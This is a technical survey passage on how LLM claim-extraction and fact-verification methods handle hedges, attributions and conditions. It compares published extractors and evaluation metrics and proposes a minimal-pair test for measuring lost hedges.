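Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's, choosing SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. This result is weak evidence of how either extractor handles hedges, because Song and colleagues asked raters which list had the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. A rater following that instruction could prefer a list in which a guess had become a flat, checkable assertion.

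Song and her co-authors also trained a smaller open model for VeriScore on lists of claims that GPT-4 had produced with the same prompts. They found its output close to GPT-4's, but noted that it sometimes "misses small words", which makes claims less specific. They do not mention hedges specifically, but a hedge is often a single short word, so a test of the prompt with GPT-4 may not predict how the trained model treats hedges.

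### Claimify's selection stage

Claimify, the extractor introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, processes each sentence in three stages. During selection, it checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes anything that isn't. It then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning (disambiguation) and writes the claims (decomposition).

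In the paper's experiments, Claimify's selection stage received the five sentences before the target sentence and the five after it, while the later stages received only the five before it. Claimify ran selection and disambiguation three times per sentence and continued only if at least two runs succeeded.

Selection rejected the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan." The model's stated reason was that "could" indicates a speculative outcome and that the sentence asserts no current fact or event. The rejection follows the prompt, which lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" among its examples of sentences with nothing to verify.

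When only part of a sentence is speculative, Claimify's selection step removes just that part. One answer stated that logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten some organisms, which "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Claimify kept the statement about the threats and cut the whole prediction, not just its hedge, so the remaining text is no stronger than the original.

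Deleting a single modifier is riskier. Claimify removed "mind blowing" from a sentence about the speed of a neutron star, and an example in the prompt shortens "playing a pivotal role" to "playing a role". In both cases the original entails the shorter version. Deleting "probably", however, makes a sentence claim more than the original did. The prompt's instruction to produce a sentence "that only contains verifiable information" does not distinguish between these cases, so a model could treat "probably" as an unverifiable comment and delete it, leaving a flat assertion. None of the published selection examples contains this error.

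Selection does not reject a sentence just because it contains a modal verb. Claimify kept both "can" and "up to" in the sentence about an explosion that "can" spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second, where "can" describes a physical capacity. The prompt rejects "Networking events can be crucial" because the statement is too general to check.

There is a good argument for discarding "could revolutionize transplantation", because a bare statement of possibility is compatible with almost any evidence, so a verifier could hardly test it. The argument is weaker for the prediction about endangered organisms, because biologists study extinction risk and their findings could support or undermine it. It is weaker still for "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge", since letters or drawings could make her authorship more or less likely. A hedge alone therefore does not make a statement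 hard to check.

The selection step keeps speculation that is attributed to a source. For example, the prompt leaves unchanged a sentence saying that some economists expect a regulation to double production costs immediately and others predict a gradual increase. A fact-checker can verify whether economists made these predictions, even though the costs lie in the future. This treats an attributed sentence as a claim about what the source said, so a verdict of "supported" would not show whether costs will double.

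The selection prompt also has a rule that a sentence about a lack of information contains no verifiable proposition. An admission of ignorance therefore produces no claim that a verifier could mark as unsupported, whereas annotators marked one in a PerplexityAI biography as unsupported.

However, the rule is broad enough to exclude both "I could not find who paid for the bridge", which outside evidence can hardly confirm or refute, and "No surviving document shows who paid for the bridge", which a fact-checker could test.

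### Claimify's treatment of unclear sources

In the disambiguation stage, Claimify checks whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on what a sentence means. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any part with only one meaning.

Claimify discarded a sentence about solar power whose attribution was ambiguous. The sentence began "According to CNN", described solar power as one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and ended with the forecast that it could dominate the US electricity grid in as little as ten years. The model could not tell whether the forecast came from CNN or from the writer, or which year the ten years started from.

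In one example in the prompt, only the source of the judgment is unclear: "Sustainable manufacturing, as emphasized by John Smith and Jane Doe, is critical" for customer support and long-term success. Smith and Doe may have said that it is critical, or they may have emphasised sustainable manufacturing while the writer supplied the judgment. The prompt requires the extractor to report that the sentence cannot be resolved.

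This guards against attributing the writer's own comment to a source, but it can also discard more than necessary. Under both readings of the solar sentence, CNN is the source of the claim that solar power is one of the best potential solutions, so an extractor could have kept that claim and discarded only the forecast.

The same stage could in principle detect a hedge of uncertain scope. "The drug probably lowers blood pressure and reduces strokes" fits the prompt's definition of structural ambiguity, since the grammar allows more than one reading. But none of the prompt's examples involves a hedge, and a model may not notice the ambiguity without such an example. If the model did notice it, Claimify would discard the sentence unless the context resolved the ambiguity.

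The prompt distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity and gives "some" and "others" as examples of words that are merely vague. A vague source such as "a local newspaper" should therefore pass.

### Claimify's decomposition stage

The decomposition prompt has the most explicit rule about sources. If a sentence indicates that a specific person or organisation said or did something, the extractor must keep that context. The prompt's example begins "John highlights the importance of transparent communication". The extracted claim must attribute this view to John, and the prompt marks "transparent communication is important" as incorrect.

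Only part of the sentence is attributed to John. The sentence also describes Project Alpha, "which aims to double customer satisfaction by the end of the year". According to the prompt, this is probably not part of what John said, so it becomes a separate claim that doesn't mention him.

A contrasting example in the disambiguation prompt has John Smith highlighting the importance of discussions between disciplines, "which can drive advancements". The prompt requires the extractor to give up on this sentence, because readers would disagree about whether the last part is John Smith's view. Both examples end in a clause that begins with "which", so the grammar does not settle the question and the extractor has to judge from the content. A project's aim reads as background, while a benefit of discussion could easily be a speaker's reason for recommending it.

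No general rule covers conditions, but one worked example includes a condition. In it, California's senate points out that its bill recommends money for new school equipment when schools submit evidence that their current equipment is outdated. The first claim in the model answer keeps the condition, but two further claims, that the bill recommends funding for computers and that it recommends funding for tablets, omit it. A verifier that received only the claim about tablets would check it without the condition.

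The same example drops "points out" from every claim. This is defensible because "point out" is normally factive, meaning that a person can point out only what is true. But *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* applies a stricter standard elsewhere, to a sentence about "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". A separate program, used to evaluate extractors, had turned this into a statement about light that omitted Einstein. The paper counts that as an error because it changes one person's viewpoint into a general assertion. "Recognition" is normally factive too, so the paper's two examples do not follow a single policy on factive words.

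The last step of the decomposition prompt adds essential context in square brackets, because each fact-checker will see only one claim. For example, "the local council" may become "the [Boston] local council". The brackets show readers what the extractor inferred. They could also carry a disclaimer from an earlier sentence, but the prompt's examples use them only to clarify names, topics and comparisons.

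### Attribution as a relation in Distill and Align

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* puts similar rules into a single prompt with four steps. The extractor finds the verifiable part of the sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, lists the relations between its parts, and writes the claims. It receives the question and two sentences on either side.

The prompt treats attributed statements as verifiable facts about what someone said or thinks, even if the content is speculative. It excludes hypotheticals, statements about missing information and unattributed speculation. In one published trace, a sentence states that Lina Medina lived a relatively private life and married in 1970, "but little else is known" about her present situation. The extractor removed the last part as a lack-of-information statement but kept the word "relatively" in the claim about her private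 life.

The extractor must look for seven kinds of relation, one of which is attribution. In the final step, it must preserve numbers, times, places, comparisons, negations and attributions, but the list does not include hedges.

The prompt gives "If X, then Y" as an example of a causal relation to identify in the third step. But its general rules, which the extractor applies in the first step, exclude hypotheticals that have no source. If the model counts the bridge condition as a hypothetical, it will discard it before looking for relations. Otherwise, it should recognise the relation, but the final list of things to preserve does not mention conditions.

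The paper also uses reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to follow the prompt. The reward has three parts, each worth up to one point: correct format, agreement between the verifier's verdict and the known label, and a checklist that another language model fills in for every claim. One checklist item is whether the claim includes the necessary qualifiers (time, attribution, conditions, scope and location). It has a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.40 for whether the claim helps to find relevant evidence.

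A lost qualifier therefore costs little. Suppose the extractor writes two claims, and one lacks its source but satisfies every other item. That claim scores 0.85 and the other scores 1. The checklist reward is their geometric mean:

> √(0.85 × 1) ≈ 0.92

The total reward falls from 3 to about 2.92 if the other two parts are unaffected.

Keeping a hedge could lower the score much more than deleting it. A claim scores zero on the checklist if the judging model decides that it is not a complete, objectively verifiable proposition, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. If the judge regarded "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge" as unverifiable, the extractor would lose the whole checklist point. Deleting "probably" would lower that claim's score by 0.15, and only if the judge counted the hedge as a necessary qualifier. Omitting the claim would not lower the checklist score as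 long as some other claim remained, because the checklist has no item for completeness. It is unknown whether training pushed the model towards deleting hedges or omitting claims.

### How often each method extracts a claim

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* ran four of these methods on the same 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, which contain 6,490 sentences. All four used the same GPT-4o model and division into sentences. The researchers added the user's question to the SAFE and DnD prompts, but the VeriScore prompt needed no changes.

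| Method | Sentences with at least one claim | Average number of claims from those sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.7% | 3.78 |
| DnD | 96.5% | 4.64 |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 3.31 |
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 2.85 |

The methods without a rule for unverifiable sentences extracted something from almost every sentence, while those that discard unverifiable material extracted nothing from a large share. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of a slightly smaller set that excluded fragments and sentences Claimify could not disambiguate. The annotators' guidelines also classified speculation and reports of failed searches as containing no factual claim, so their figure does not show that discarding such sentences is right.

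These percentages cover all sentences, hedged or not. The answers also contain advice, general introductions, questions to the user and lists of references, which a method may skip without discarding a hedge. The gap of 18 percentage points between Claimify and VeriScore therefore does not show that VeriScore discards more hedged statements.

SAFE extracted nothing from about 84 of the 6,490 sentences, which limits how many hedged sentences it can have discarded. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the sentences were hedged, or 649. Even if all 84 skipped sentences were hedged, SAFE would have extracted at least one claim from 87% of the hedged ones. The same calculation gives at least 65% for DnD, but no useful limit for Claimify or VeriScore, because each skipped far more than 649 sentences. The calculation does not show whether the extracted claims kept their hedges.

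Selection, rather than disambiguation, was the main reason Claimify extracted no claims from a sentence. According to the paper's figures, Claimify extracted nothing from almost 42% of sentences. Only 9% of sentences failed disambiguation or were fragments or otherwise invalid, and the decomposition stage rarely produced no claims, so selection must have rejected at least 32%.

### The bridge answer under each policy

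The table shows the results of applying the prompts and descriptions above to the bridge answer by hand. None of these results are output from the systems, and a model may not follow its instructions.

| Sentence | FActScore, SAFE, DnD | VeriScore | Claimify | Distill and Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed in 1931 | Extract | Extract | Extract | Extract |
| Probably designed by Elena Marsh | Extract; hedge depends on the model | Extract; hedge depends on the model | Discard as speculation, or extract with or without the hedge | Discard as speculation, or extract with or without the hedge |
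| Two deaths, according to a local newspaper | Extract; source depends on the model | Extract; source depends on the model | Extract with the source | Extract with the source |
| Span of 310 metres if the survey is accurate | Extract; condition depends on the model | Discard if the model counts it as hypothetical | No clear rule | Conflicting rules |
| Could not find who paid | Probably extract | Probably discard | Discard | Discard |

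Claimify's treatment of the sentence about the designer is the hardest to predict. Its prompt illustrates speculation with possible future benefits and broad generalisations, whereas the designer's identity is a specific fact about the past, which favours extraction. But the model's reasoning about "could revolutionize transplantation" relied on a speculative word, and the same reasoning would discard the sentence about Marsh. Since Claimify needs two successes in three runs, a borderline sentence like this one might be kept on one occasion and dropped on another.

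VeriScore's prompt has no explicit rule for the last sentence. VeriScore would probably return "No verifiable claim", because the writer's failed search resembles a personal experience, which the prompt excludes, and a verifier could not check it against outside sources.

On the strictest reading, Claimify and Distill and Align both reduce the answer to two claims: the bridge was completed in 1931, and a local newspaper reported two deaths. Both claims are faithful to the answer. But the list omits the guess about the designer, the conditional length and the admission about funding, so someone who read only the list could not tell that the writer had been unsure of anything. An extractor with no rule could, at worst, produce the flattened list from the beginning.

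If the answer had instead read "Local historians think that Elena Marsh designed it", both Claimify and Distill and Align would have a clear instruction to keep the sentence and its source. Readers would still be about as unsure who designed the bridge, but the extractor would have a checkable claim about what local historians think.

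## Measuring the loss before any fact-checking

A prompt shows only what an extractor should do with a hedge. An evaluator can measure how often the extractor does it by comparing the list of claims with the answer, without checking any facts. No one appears to have published a count of how often extractors drop hedges, sources or conditions. Several evaluations do compare claims with their source text, and the design of each determines which of these errors could affect its results.

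### The entailment test used on Claimify

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* tested 70,329 claims that four methods had extracted from the Copilot answers. GPT-4o judged one claim at a time, given the user's question, an excerpt from the answer and the source sentence. The prompt instructed it to describe how a reader would understand the sentence in context, split the claim into its elements, and decide whether the sentence guarantees each element. It was not allowed to use outside knowledge.

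| Method | Claims tested | Entailed | Not entailed (approximate number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 59 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 124 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 775 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 3,021 |

The difference between VeriScore and Claimify was not statistically significant. The other differences were.

The researchers checked the judge by labelling 80 claims themselves, 20 from each method, and disagreed with it on five. The judge had rejected two sound claims because their support was spread over several sentences, and had accepted three unsound ones. One described the Curiosity rover as NASA's, a detail missing from the answer. Another placed critics of the Eiffel Tower at the 1889 World's Fair, and the third credited a whole list of medical advances with an effect that the answer attributed only to digital health tools.

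Three wrong acceptances in 80 is a rate of 3.75%, which is higher than the total failure rate reported for VeriScore or Claimify. With a sample of 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 11%, so the scores near 99% may be too high.

The most common errors among the failed claims were outside knowledge and invalid inference. The paper gives no separate rate for lost hedges, and the overall scores are a poor guide to how often they occur. If 5% of a method's claims came from hedged statements, Claimify's 1% failure rate would be compatible with losing the hedge in one in five of those claims, and SAFE's 3.4% with losing it in about two in three. Claimify and VeriScore also discard many speculative statements before writing any claims, so there are fewer hedges to lose.

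The judge's instructions are clearer about sources. Under the prompt's Statements and Actions Rule, "John reported X" is a statement about what John said, so it does not entail X. An extractor that drops "John reported" should therefore fail. But the judge must ignore the attribution when the answer refers to an undefined source, as in "Based on the search results", or when the writer is the source, as in "I know the following information".

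These exceptions suit Copilot answers, which are full of numbered citations, but they could also let real errors pass. "According to a local newspaper" resembles the first exception, and if the judge applied it, the unattributed claim that two workers died would pass. "I believe" resembles the second, although it is a hedge. None of the prompt's three worked examples contains a hedge, so it is hard to predict how the judge would treat one.

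The judge also saw only the context that each method had used for extraction. If a hedge such as "What follows is my best guess" came before that context, neither the extractor nor the judge could take it into account.

Finally, the test runs in only one direction, so it misses hedges added during extraction. The extracted claim "The bridge was possibly completed in 1931" passes even when the answer stated the date without a hedge.

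### How the coverage score treats speculation

The same paper measures coverage, or whether the claims include everything verifiable in a sentence and leave out the rest. One prompt has a language model divide the sentence into elements and label each as verifiable or unverifiable. A second prompt has a model judge whether the claims state or strongly imply each element. The extractor gains credit for covering verifiable elements and omitting unverifiable ones, and loses credit for explicitly including an unverifiable one.

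This partly makes up for the one-way entailment test. "The bridge was possibly completed in 1931" does not state or strongly imply that the bridge was completed in 1931, so a careful judge would mark that element as missing.

The result for speculation depends on how the first prompt labels it. That prompt never mentions speculation, and its examples of unverifiable material are a generic statement, an interpretation and single words such as "notable" and "powerful". The guidelines for the human annotators do mention speculation and classify it as unverifiable.

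The element-level analysis covered only the 81% of sentences for which the model and the annotators agreed on whether there was anything to verify. When a sentence contained only speculation and the annotators marked it as having no factual claim, an extractor could not gain credit by keeping the speculation with its hedge. The extractor gained credit for omitting the sentence if the model agreed with the annotators, and the analysis excluded the sentence if the model disagreed.

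A different problem arises when the model labels only one word as unverifiable, because the coverage prompt then requires the judge to ignore that word. If the model labeled "probably" this way, a claim without the hedge would count as fully covering the hedged statement. The table applies both possibilities to "It was probably designed by Elena Marsh". It is unknown which one would occur.

| Extractor's output | Entailment test | Coverage if the whole statement is labelled unverifiable | Coverage if only "probably" is labelled unverifiable |
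|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge. | Pass | Error | Credit |
| Elena Marsh designed the bridge. | Fail | Error, unless the judge considers the element only implied | Credit |
| No claim | Nothing to test | Credit | Error |

The published figures group speculation with opinions, advice and generic statements. VeriScore correctly left out 96.9% of unverifiable elements and Claimify 88.8%, compared with 26.2% for SAFE and 19.5% for DnD. Some of the errors counted against SAFE and DnD may be hedged claims they extracted faithfully.

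The coverage judge also tended to mark elements as covered when they were not. The researchers reviewed 806 of its labels and disagreed with 25, and 24 of those were errors of this kind. In one case, the element was that gene therapy aims to treat diseases by delivering corrected versions of faulty genes. The extracted claims mentioned the aim and the delivery separately but never connected them. A judge that accepts this might also accept "The 1928 survey is accurate" and "The span of the bridge is 310 metres" as covering a sentence that joins them with "if".

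### Einstein's recognition

The researchers checked the elements for 80 sentences and found the error about Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed. The model had listed the statement twice, once attributed to Einstein and once as a plain fact about light. The researchers rejected the second version.

That verdict is doubtful under the paper's own definition of entailment, because "recognition" is factive. It does follow from the Statements and Actions Rule, but that rule treats "found", "reported" and "emphasizes" alike, so it is stricter than the definition it is supposed to implement.

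Whichever standard is right, the unattributed element could distort the coverage score. An extractor that wrote only "Einstein recognized that light always travels at a constant speed" might lose credit for not also stating the fact without attributing it to Einstein. The researchers found this fault in one of the 80 sentences, but they do not report how many had a source that the model could have dropped.

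### Why added context cannot restore a hedge

The paper's third test looks for missing context. A model writes the fullest version of a claim that the question and answer allow. The test then searches for evidence on the original and fuller versions separately and compares the verdicts. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a podcast episode about electric vehicles. A search could turn up his opposition to healthcare regulation, and a verifier might then call the claim false even though the answer was right. With Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had an acceptable result, compared with about 78% for each of the other methods.

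The evaluation removes every claim that failed the entailment test before it compares verdicts. If "Elena Marsh designed the bridge" failed that test because it had lost its hedge, the claim never reaches the comparison. Comparing verdicts would in principle be a good way to find the missing hedge, because restoring "probably" could change the verdict.

If the judge missed the error, the model still cannot restore a lost hedge or attribution, because the fuller version must entail the original claim. "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge" does not entail that she designed it, and "According to a local newspaper, two workers died" does not entail that they died. The model may add the bridge's location or Marsh's profession because such details make the claim more specific, whereas a hedge weakens it.

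The evaluation also left out claims from sentences where the annotators found nothing factual, which would include most pure speculation. After all exclusions, 49,791 claims remained, 68% of the total.

### CREDENCE's score for reporting verbs

*CREDENCE* comes closer to measuring the loss. Its extraction prompt requires the model to split sentences, preserve entities, "keep the same modality/reporting verb" and never rewrite reported intentions as events. The paper reports two versions of a score called modality consistency. Across the systems tested, the version based on an entailment model ranges from 0.98 to 0.99, and the version based on the list of 27 verbs ranges from 0.95 to 0.97.

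The list omits "may", "might", "probably" and "think", so the second version measures whether attribution survives and ignores most hedges. It also omits "says", though it includes "said" and "saying", so the list as printed would miss one of the paper's own examples of weakened attribution, a sentence beginning "Facebook post Says".

The scores are hard to interpret because the paper gives no formula for them. It is unclear whether they cover all sentences or only those with a reporting verb. If one sentence in ten had such a verb and the extractor lost half of those verbs, a score over all sentences would still be 0.95. The paper refers readers to an appendix for an analysis of how well the two versions agree, but the appendix contains only the verb list.

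Modality consistency also has no effect on whether a list of claims passes *CREDENCE*'s own checks. These require that each claim makes a single assertion, that all names and numbers survive, and that no claims are duplicates. A list could pass all three even if every "may" had been turned into a plain statement of fact.

The paper's main quality score probably wouldn't detect the change either. It converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures how close the vectors are to those of reference claims. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94 out of 1 for similarity. If sentences about two different events can score that high, removing one adverb is unlikely to change the score much, although the paper does not test this.

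Conditions are at greater risk. *CREDENCE* counts any adverbial clause, which includes "if" clauses, as a sign that a claim contains more than one assertion. It would therefore flag "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span of the bridge is 310 metres", and the repair it describes would split the claim at the clause boundary, separating the condition from the measurement. The check for names and numbers would not detect this, because "1928" and "310" would both still appear in the list.

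The software may not make this split. The prompt mentions splitting at "and", "because", "but" and "so", and none of the repair functions the paper names refers to "if". But the faithful claim would still be flagged, and *CREDENCE* can then have the language model rewrite the list. No experiment in the paper tests a conditional sentence.

The paper splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. Both claims follow from the original, since "because" presents both events as real, and only the causal link is lost. Neither claim would follow if the sentence began with "if" instead.

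The paper also describes cases in which the FActScore prompt dropped a source. In one, "said they thought" became a bare statement of belief, while *CREDENCE* kept the reporting verb. These selected cases show that the error occurs in real output, but not how often it occurs.

### A two-way metric trained on missing claims

A metric that tests entailment in both directions could detect both strengthening and weakening. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes one. Its correctness score is the share of extracted claims that the original text entails, and its completeness score is the probability that the combined claims entail the original. A third score penalises overlapping claims. Correctness should fall if "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge" is extracted as "Elena Marsh designed the bridge", and completeness should fall if "The bridge was completed in 1931" is extracted as "The bridge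 was possibly completed in 1931".

Whether the metric detects these changes depends on the examples used to train it. Huang took Wikipedia summaries of 180 people, events and other subjects, had a language model split them repeatedly into smaller claims, and fine-tuned an entailment model on the results. The negative examples for completeness were lists with some of the claims removed, and those for correctness were claims taken from a different part of the summary. No negative example was the right claim with its hedge deleted, so the training never penalised the model for ignoring a missing hedge.

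The positive examples could even train a model to drop hedges. A language model wrote them, and a second prompt was used to check that they preserved the original meaning. If the first step dropped a "probably" and the check missed it, the unhedged claim became an example of a correct extraction.

The test results suggest that the model learned a narrow task. It classified 99.14% of Huang's own test pairs correctly, but only 83.34% of pairs from SNLI and 71.95% from MultiNLI, two general collections of entailment examples. An existing entailment model scored about 90% on Huang's pairs and 94% on MultiNLI, though it had the advantage of training on both general collections. Still, a metric that misclassifies more than a quarter of MultiNLI pairs cannot be assumed to handle hedges it never saw in training.

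Huang also used the three scores as rewards to train an extractor. The correctness score of the largest version rose from 98.94% to 98.96%. This change is too small to show whether the rewards encouraged the extractor to keep hedges.

### Whether judging models notice a hedge

All these tests depend on a model that treats "probably p" and "p" as different statements, and older entailment models were known to handle related wording poorly. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How Well Do NLI Models Capture Verb Veridicality?*, tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences in which a verb introduces a statement. Human readers tended to assume that the statement was true more often than linguistic theory predicts, and BERT did so even more. A model with this bias would accept claims that had lost their attribution.

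In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers more often than a specialised entailment model did. GPT-4o disagreed with them on five of 80 claims. On the same claims, the entailment model disagreed 32 times when it saw only the source sentence and 12 times when it also saw the question and context. The reported causes were unresolved pronouns, a limit on input length and claims that combined several parts of the context, so the comparison provides little evidence about hedges.

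A related task provides better evidence on hedges. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models that process both text and images whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. They then had a language model rewrite each claim in a more cautious tone. To measure confidence, they ran each verifying model ten times per claim and recorded how often it answered "support".

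Cautious wording raised the share of "support" answers in all 11 models. The share rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for claims that the evidence supported and by 2 to 9 points for claims that the evidence refuted. In a second experiment, the rewriting model inserted a single cautious word and left the rest of the claim unchanged. The share of "support" answers for refuted claims again rose in every model, by 1 to 4 points. Inserting a decorative word such as "noteworthy" had no consistent effect.

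The increase is in the right direction, because a weaker claim is easier to support. It suggests that these models do not simply ignore cautious words, but they may still not reliably reject a flat claim extracted from a hedged sentence, which requires comparing two texts rather than a text and an image. Some of the cautious words also changed what was claimed. In one printed example, the rewrite put "approximately", "about" and "roughly" before percentages, which changes the quantity rather than how committed the writer is to the claim.

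Human judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing are not a safe substitute. Four language researchers judged 282 of the rewritten claims in Wu and colleagues' study and considered 81.8% consistent with the original. They accepted at least 74.5% of the claims for every type of rewriting, including the two that made the tone more cautious. They often disagreed about which claims had changed. An annotator who regards caution as style will accept a claim that has lost its hedge, so a study of extraction would have to ask annotators about commitment directly.

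### A minimal-pair test

The missing measurement would take fairly little work. It could use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Elena Marsh designed the bridge" and "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge". An evaluator could write the same statement at several levels of commitment, place each version in the same surrounding text, and run the extractor on all of them. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the extracted claims must come from the hedge.

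The statements should be about invented people and places. Outside knowledge was among the most common causes of failed claims in Claimify's evaluation, and it might lead an extractor to delete "probably" from "Paris is probably the capital of France."

The evaluator then records the commitment level of each extracted claim. This is easier than a general entailment test because the content is known in advance, so the evaluator only has to judge whether the claim presents it as certain, probable or possible. Matching words would not be enough, since a claim can replace "probably" with "likely" without changing the meaning. A language model could assign the levels if people checked a sample of its decisions.

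The table shows how the results might look for 100 statements at each level. The numbers are invented.

| Level in the answer | Claim is certain | Claim is probable | Claim is possible | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Probable | 30 | 55 | 3 | 12 |
| Possible | 10 | 8 | 50 | 32 |

The extractor strengthened 48 statements. It changed 30 from probable to certain, and 18 from possible to probable or certain. Only the 200 hedged statements could be strengthened, so the rate is 48 ÷ 200, or 24%. The extractor weakened 4 of the 200 statements that were certain or probable, a rate of 2%. A single error rate would hide the direction of these errors, which nearly always made a statement more certain.

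Omissions need a separate rate, because without one, an extractor that discarded every hedged statement would look perfect, with a strengthening rate of zero. Here the extractor produced no claim for 44 of the 200 hedged statements (22%), compared with 2% of the certain ones. It also helps to calculate the strengthening rate among only the hedged statements that did produce a claim, which here is 48 of 156, or about 31%.

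Sources and conditions do not fit on this scale. "A local newspaper reported two deaths" cannot be ranked as more or less certain than "Two workers probably died", because the first does not show whether the writer believes the report. For sources, the evaluator would record whether the extractor kept, dropped or changed the source, or added one to a statement that had none. For conditions, the evaluator would record whether the extractor kept them, dropped them or split them into separate claims.

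The same method could test the harder cases. One version might put the hedge in a heading or an earlier sentence, and another might place "probably" before two verbs joined by "and". Sentences where "can" expresses ability would show whether an extractor deletes modal verbs in general or only hedges. Sentences with "discovered" would show whether it keeps a source it could safely omit.

With 100 statements per level, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an extractor that often drops hedges from one that rarely does. But invented sentences with one prominent hedge may be easier for an extractor to handle than real answers, in which several qualifications can overlap. The Copilot answers used to evaluate Claimify are public, so an evaluator could also label the hedged sentences among them and record what happens to each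 hedge. The evaluator could then estimate how common the error is in ordinary text and use the minimal pairs to find which wording causes it.

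## Effects on factuality scores

Even when an extractor keeps every hedge, the verifier still has to decide what counts as support for a hedged claim. Evidence that gives 1931 as the year of completion supports "The bridge was completed in 1931". It is less clear what evidence would support "Elena Marsh may have designed the bridge", and the formula for factual precision does not specify this.

### What "supported" means for a hedged claim

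A verifier could apply one of three standards to a claim with "may", such as "Marsh may have designed the bridge". A strict verifier ignores the hedge and looks for evidence that she designed it. A lenient verifier accepts the claim unless the evidence shows that she did not. A matching verifier accepts it only if the evidence is uncertain too, for instance because historians disagree about the designer.

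| What the evidence shows | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier | Matching verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh designed the bridge | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Marsh may have designed the bridge | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| Someone else designed the bridge | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Nothing about the designer | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |

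In the top row, "may" would mislead readers about how settled the matter is, which is a reason for the matching verifier to reject the claim, even though the rejection looks harsh because "p" entails "possibly p". The lenient standard is too weak if the claim has "probably" instead of "may", because a lack of contrary evidence does not make Marsh the likely designer.

The bottom row has the largest effect on scores, because searches often find nothing decisive. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results. If every claim had contained "may", a strict verifier would still have accepted only the 55% that the search results supported, while a lenient verifier would have accepted all but the 9 contradicted claims, or 97%.

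Published definitions of "supported" only partly settle which standard applies. VeriScore requires the evidence to support every part of a claim, and a part need not be a complete statement, so "probably" could count as one. But in the example Song et al. give, the parts are an event, a date and a place.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries generated by a language model, has a more precise rule. The evidence must state the claim or directly imply it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is always "insufficient". This rule excludes the lenient standard, but the verifier should still accept "may" in the table's top two rows, since "Marsh may have designed the bridge" follows from the statement that she designed it.

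Evidence for medical claims can conflict. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence and ambiguous. Its verifier chooses "ambiguous" when the retrieved passages disagree. But disagreement between studies is a good reason to write "The drug may reduce strokes", so a verifier that checks whether a claim's hedge matches the evidence would accept that claim.

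Huang and colleagues tested the effect of counting "ambiguous" claims as errors, using answers that clinicians had checked. Counting only refuted claims as errors caught 25.6% of the errors the clinicians had found. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" claims as well raised that figure to 55.8%, but the share of flagged errors that were real fell from 56.4% to 47.1%. A developer who wants to catch more errors therefore has a reason to count "ambiguous" claims as errors, which would penalise a model for correctly hedging on a disputed question.

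### What "supported" means for sources and conditions

A verifier could count "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction" as supported if the newspaper reported the deaths, or only if two workers died. Either standard can produce misleading scores. "Ptolemy taught that the Sun moves round the Earth" is accurate, but a verifier that checked only the astronomy would reject it. If the verifier checked only the attribution, an answer made up of ten false rumours, each correctly attributed to a real source, could score 1.0.

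VeriScore's rule about parts could lead a verifier to require evidence both that the newspaper reported the deaths and that they occurred. This is stricter than requiring either one alone. A history of the bridge that records the deaths without mentioning the newspaper would then not be enough.

The verifier can choose better between readings of a claim if it sees the question and the answer, because they often show what the writer meant. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news responses, gives its raters the prompt, the full response and its date along with each claim.

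*DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, has the verifier judge each sentence word for word, with the whole report as context, so no extractor can remove a hedge. But if any part of a sentence is inconclusive, the whole sentence is labeled inconclusive. In "The bridge was completed in 1931 and was probably designed by Elena Marsh", a strict verifier that found nothing about Marsh would also give no credit for the date.

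The score for a conditional claim can depend on how the verifier reads "if". *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt to decide whether a claim is verifiable. The prompt accepts claims that contain an explicit condition and rejects purely hypothetical claims without one, so it would accept "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span of the bridge is 310 metres". A verifier would naturally check whether the survey gives 310 metres. On the simplest logical reading of "if", however, the claim is also true whenever the survey is wrong, so a verifier using that reading would reward any statement with a false condition.

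### How verifiers treat hedged claims

Little direct evidence shows which standard a verifier applies. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that medical verifiers limited to two verdicts gave "true" only when they had exact supporting evidence, and gave "false" for various reasons. This suggests that such verifiers are strict when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, although the finding covers claims in general, not hedged ones in particular.

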